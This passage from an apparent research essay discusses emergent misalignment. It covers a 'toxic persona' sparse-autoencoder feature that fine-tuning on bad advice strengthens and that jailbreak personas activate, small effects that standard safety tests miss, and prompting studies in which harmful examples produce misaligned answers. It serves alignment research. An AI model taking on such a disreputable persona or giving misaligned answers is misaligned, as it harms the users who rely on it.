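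Research on emergent misalignment suggests how such an influence might work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in its activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

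In pretraining text, this feature responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which normally appear in the user's turn, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms to represent a disreputable speaker and to behave like one. Training the model to predict hostile requests might strengthen those mechanisms, and later training could then activate them in the assistant.

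There are good reasons not to overstate this. The researchers didn't train on user turns, and a politely worded request for help with a crime may barely activate the feature. GPT-4o had also learned the feature from ordinary pretraining text, so refusal dialogues aren't needed to create it. The damage was also easy to undo in their experiments, where fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

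But standard safety tests could miss a small effect. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model showed no misalignment in the researchers' tests. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. When comparing pretraining with and without masked requests, it would therefore help to examine the models' activations as well as their answers.

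Evidence is mixed on how readily training with ordinary next-token loss carries traits from one role to another. In OLMo, supervised fine-tuning produced no visible coin-flip bias and left the reaction to self-written text confined to the assistant's turn. Pretraining on user turns uses the same kind of loss, so perhaps its effects would also stay mostly within the user's turn. But the harmful-advice adapters also learned by predicting example answers, and they changed the user's turn. They started from finished assistants, in which preference training may already have linked the roles more closely, so a base model in the middle of pretraining might respond differently.

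Prompting experiments offer some indirect support for masking. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed the same harmful answers in a Gemini model's prompt, either as examples of how an assistant replies or as documents to consult, and then asked unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time with the documents, and the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the examples. But when the researchers told the model to continue the style and attitude of documents containing harmful financial advice, the rate rose to 68 percent.

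In that model, reading harmful text had little effect unless the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. A masked request is similar to the documents, because the model only reads it. The comparison is loose, because the experiment didn't change any weights and the harmful text was an assistant's answers, not a user's requests. Several other models showed no difference between the examples and the documents.
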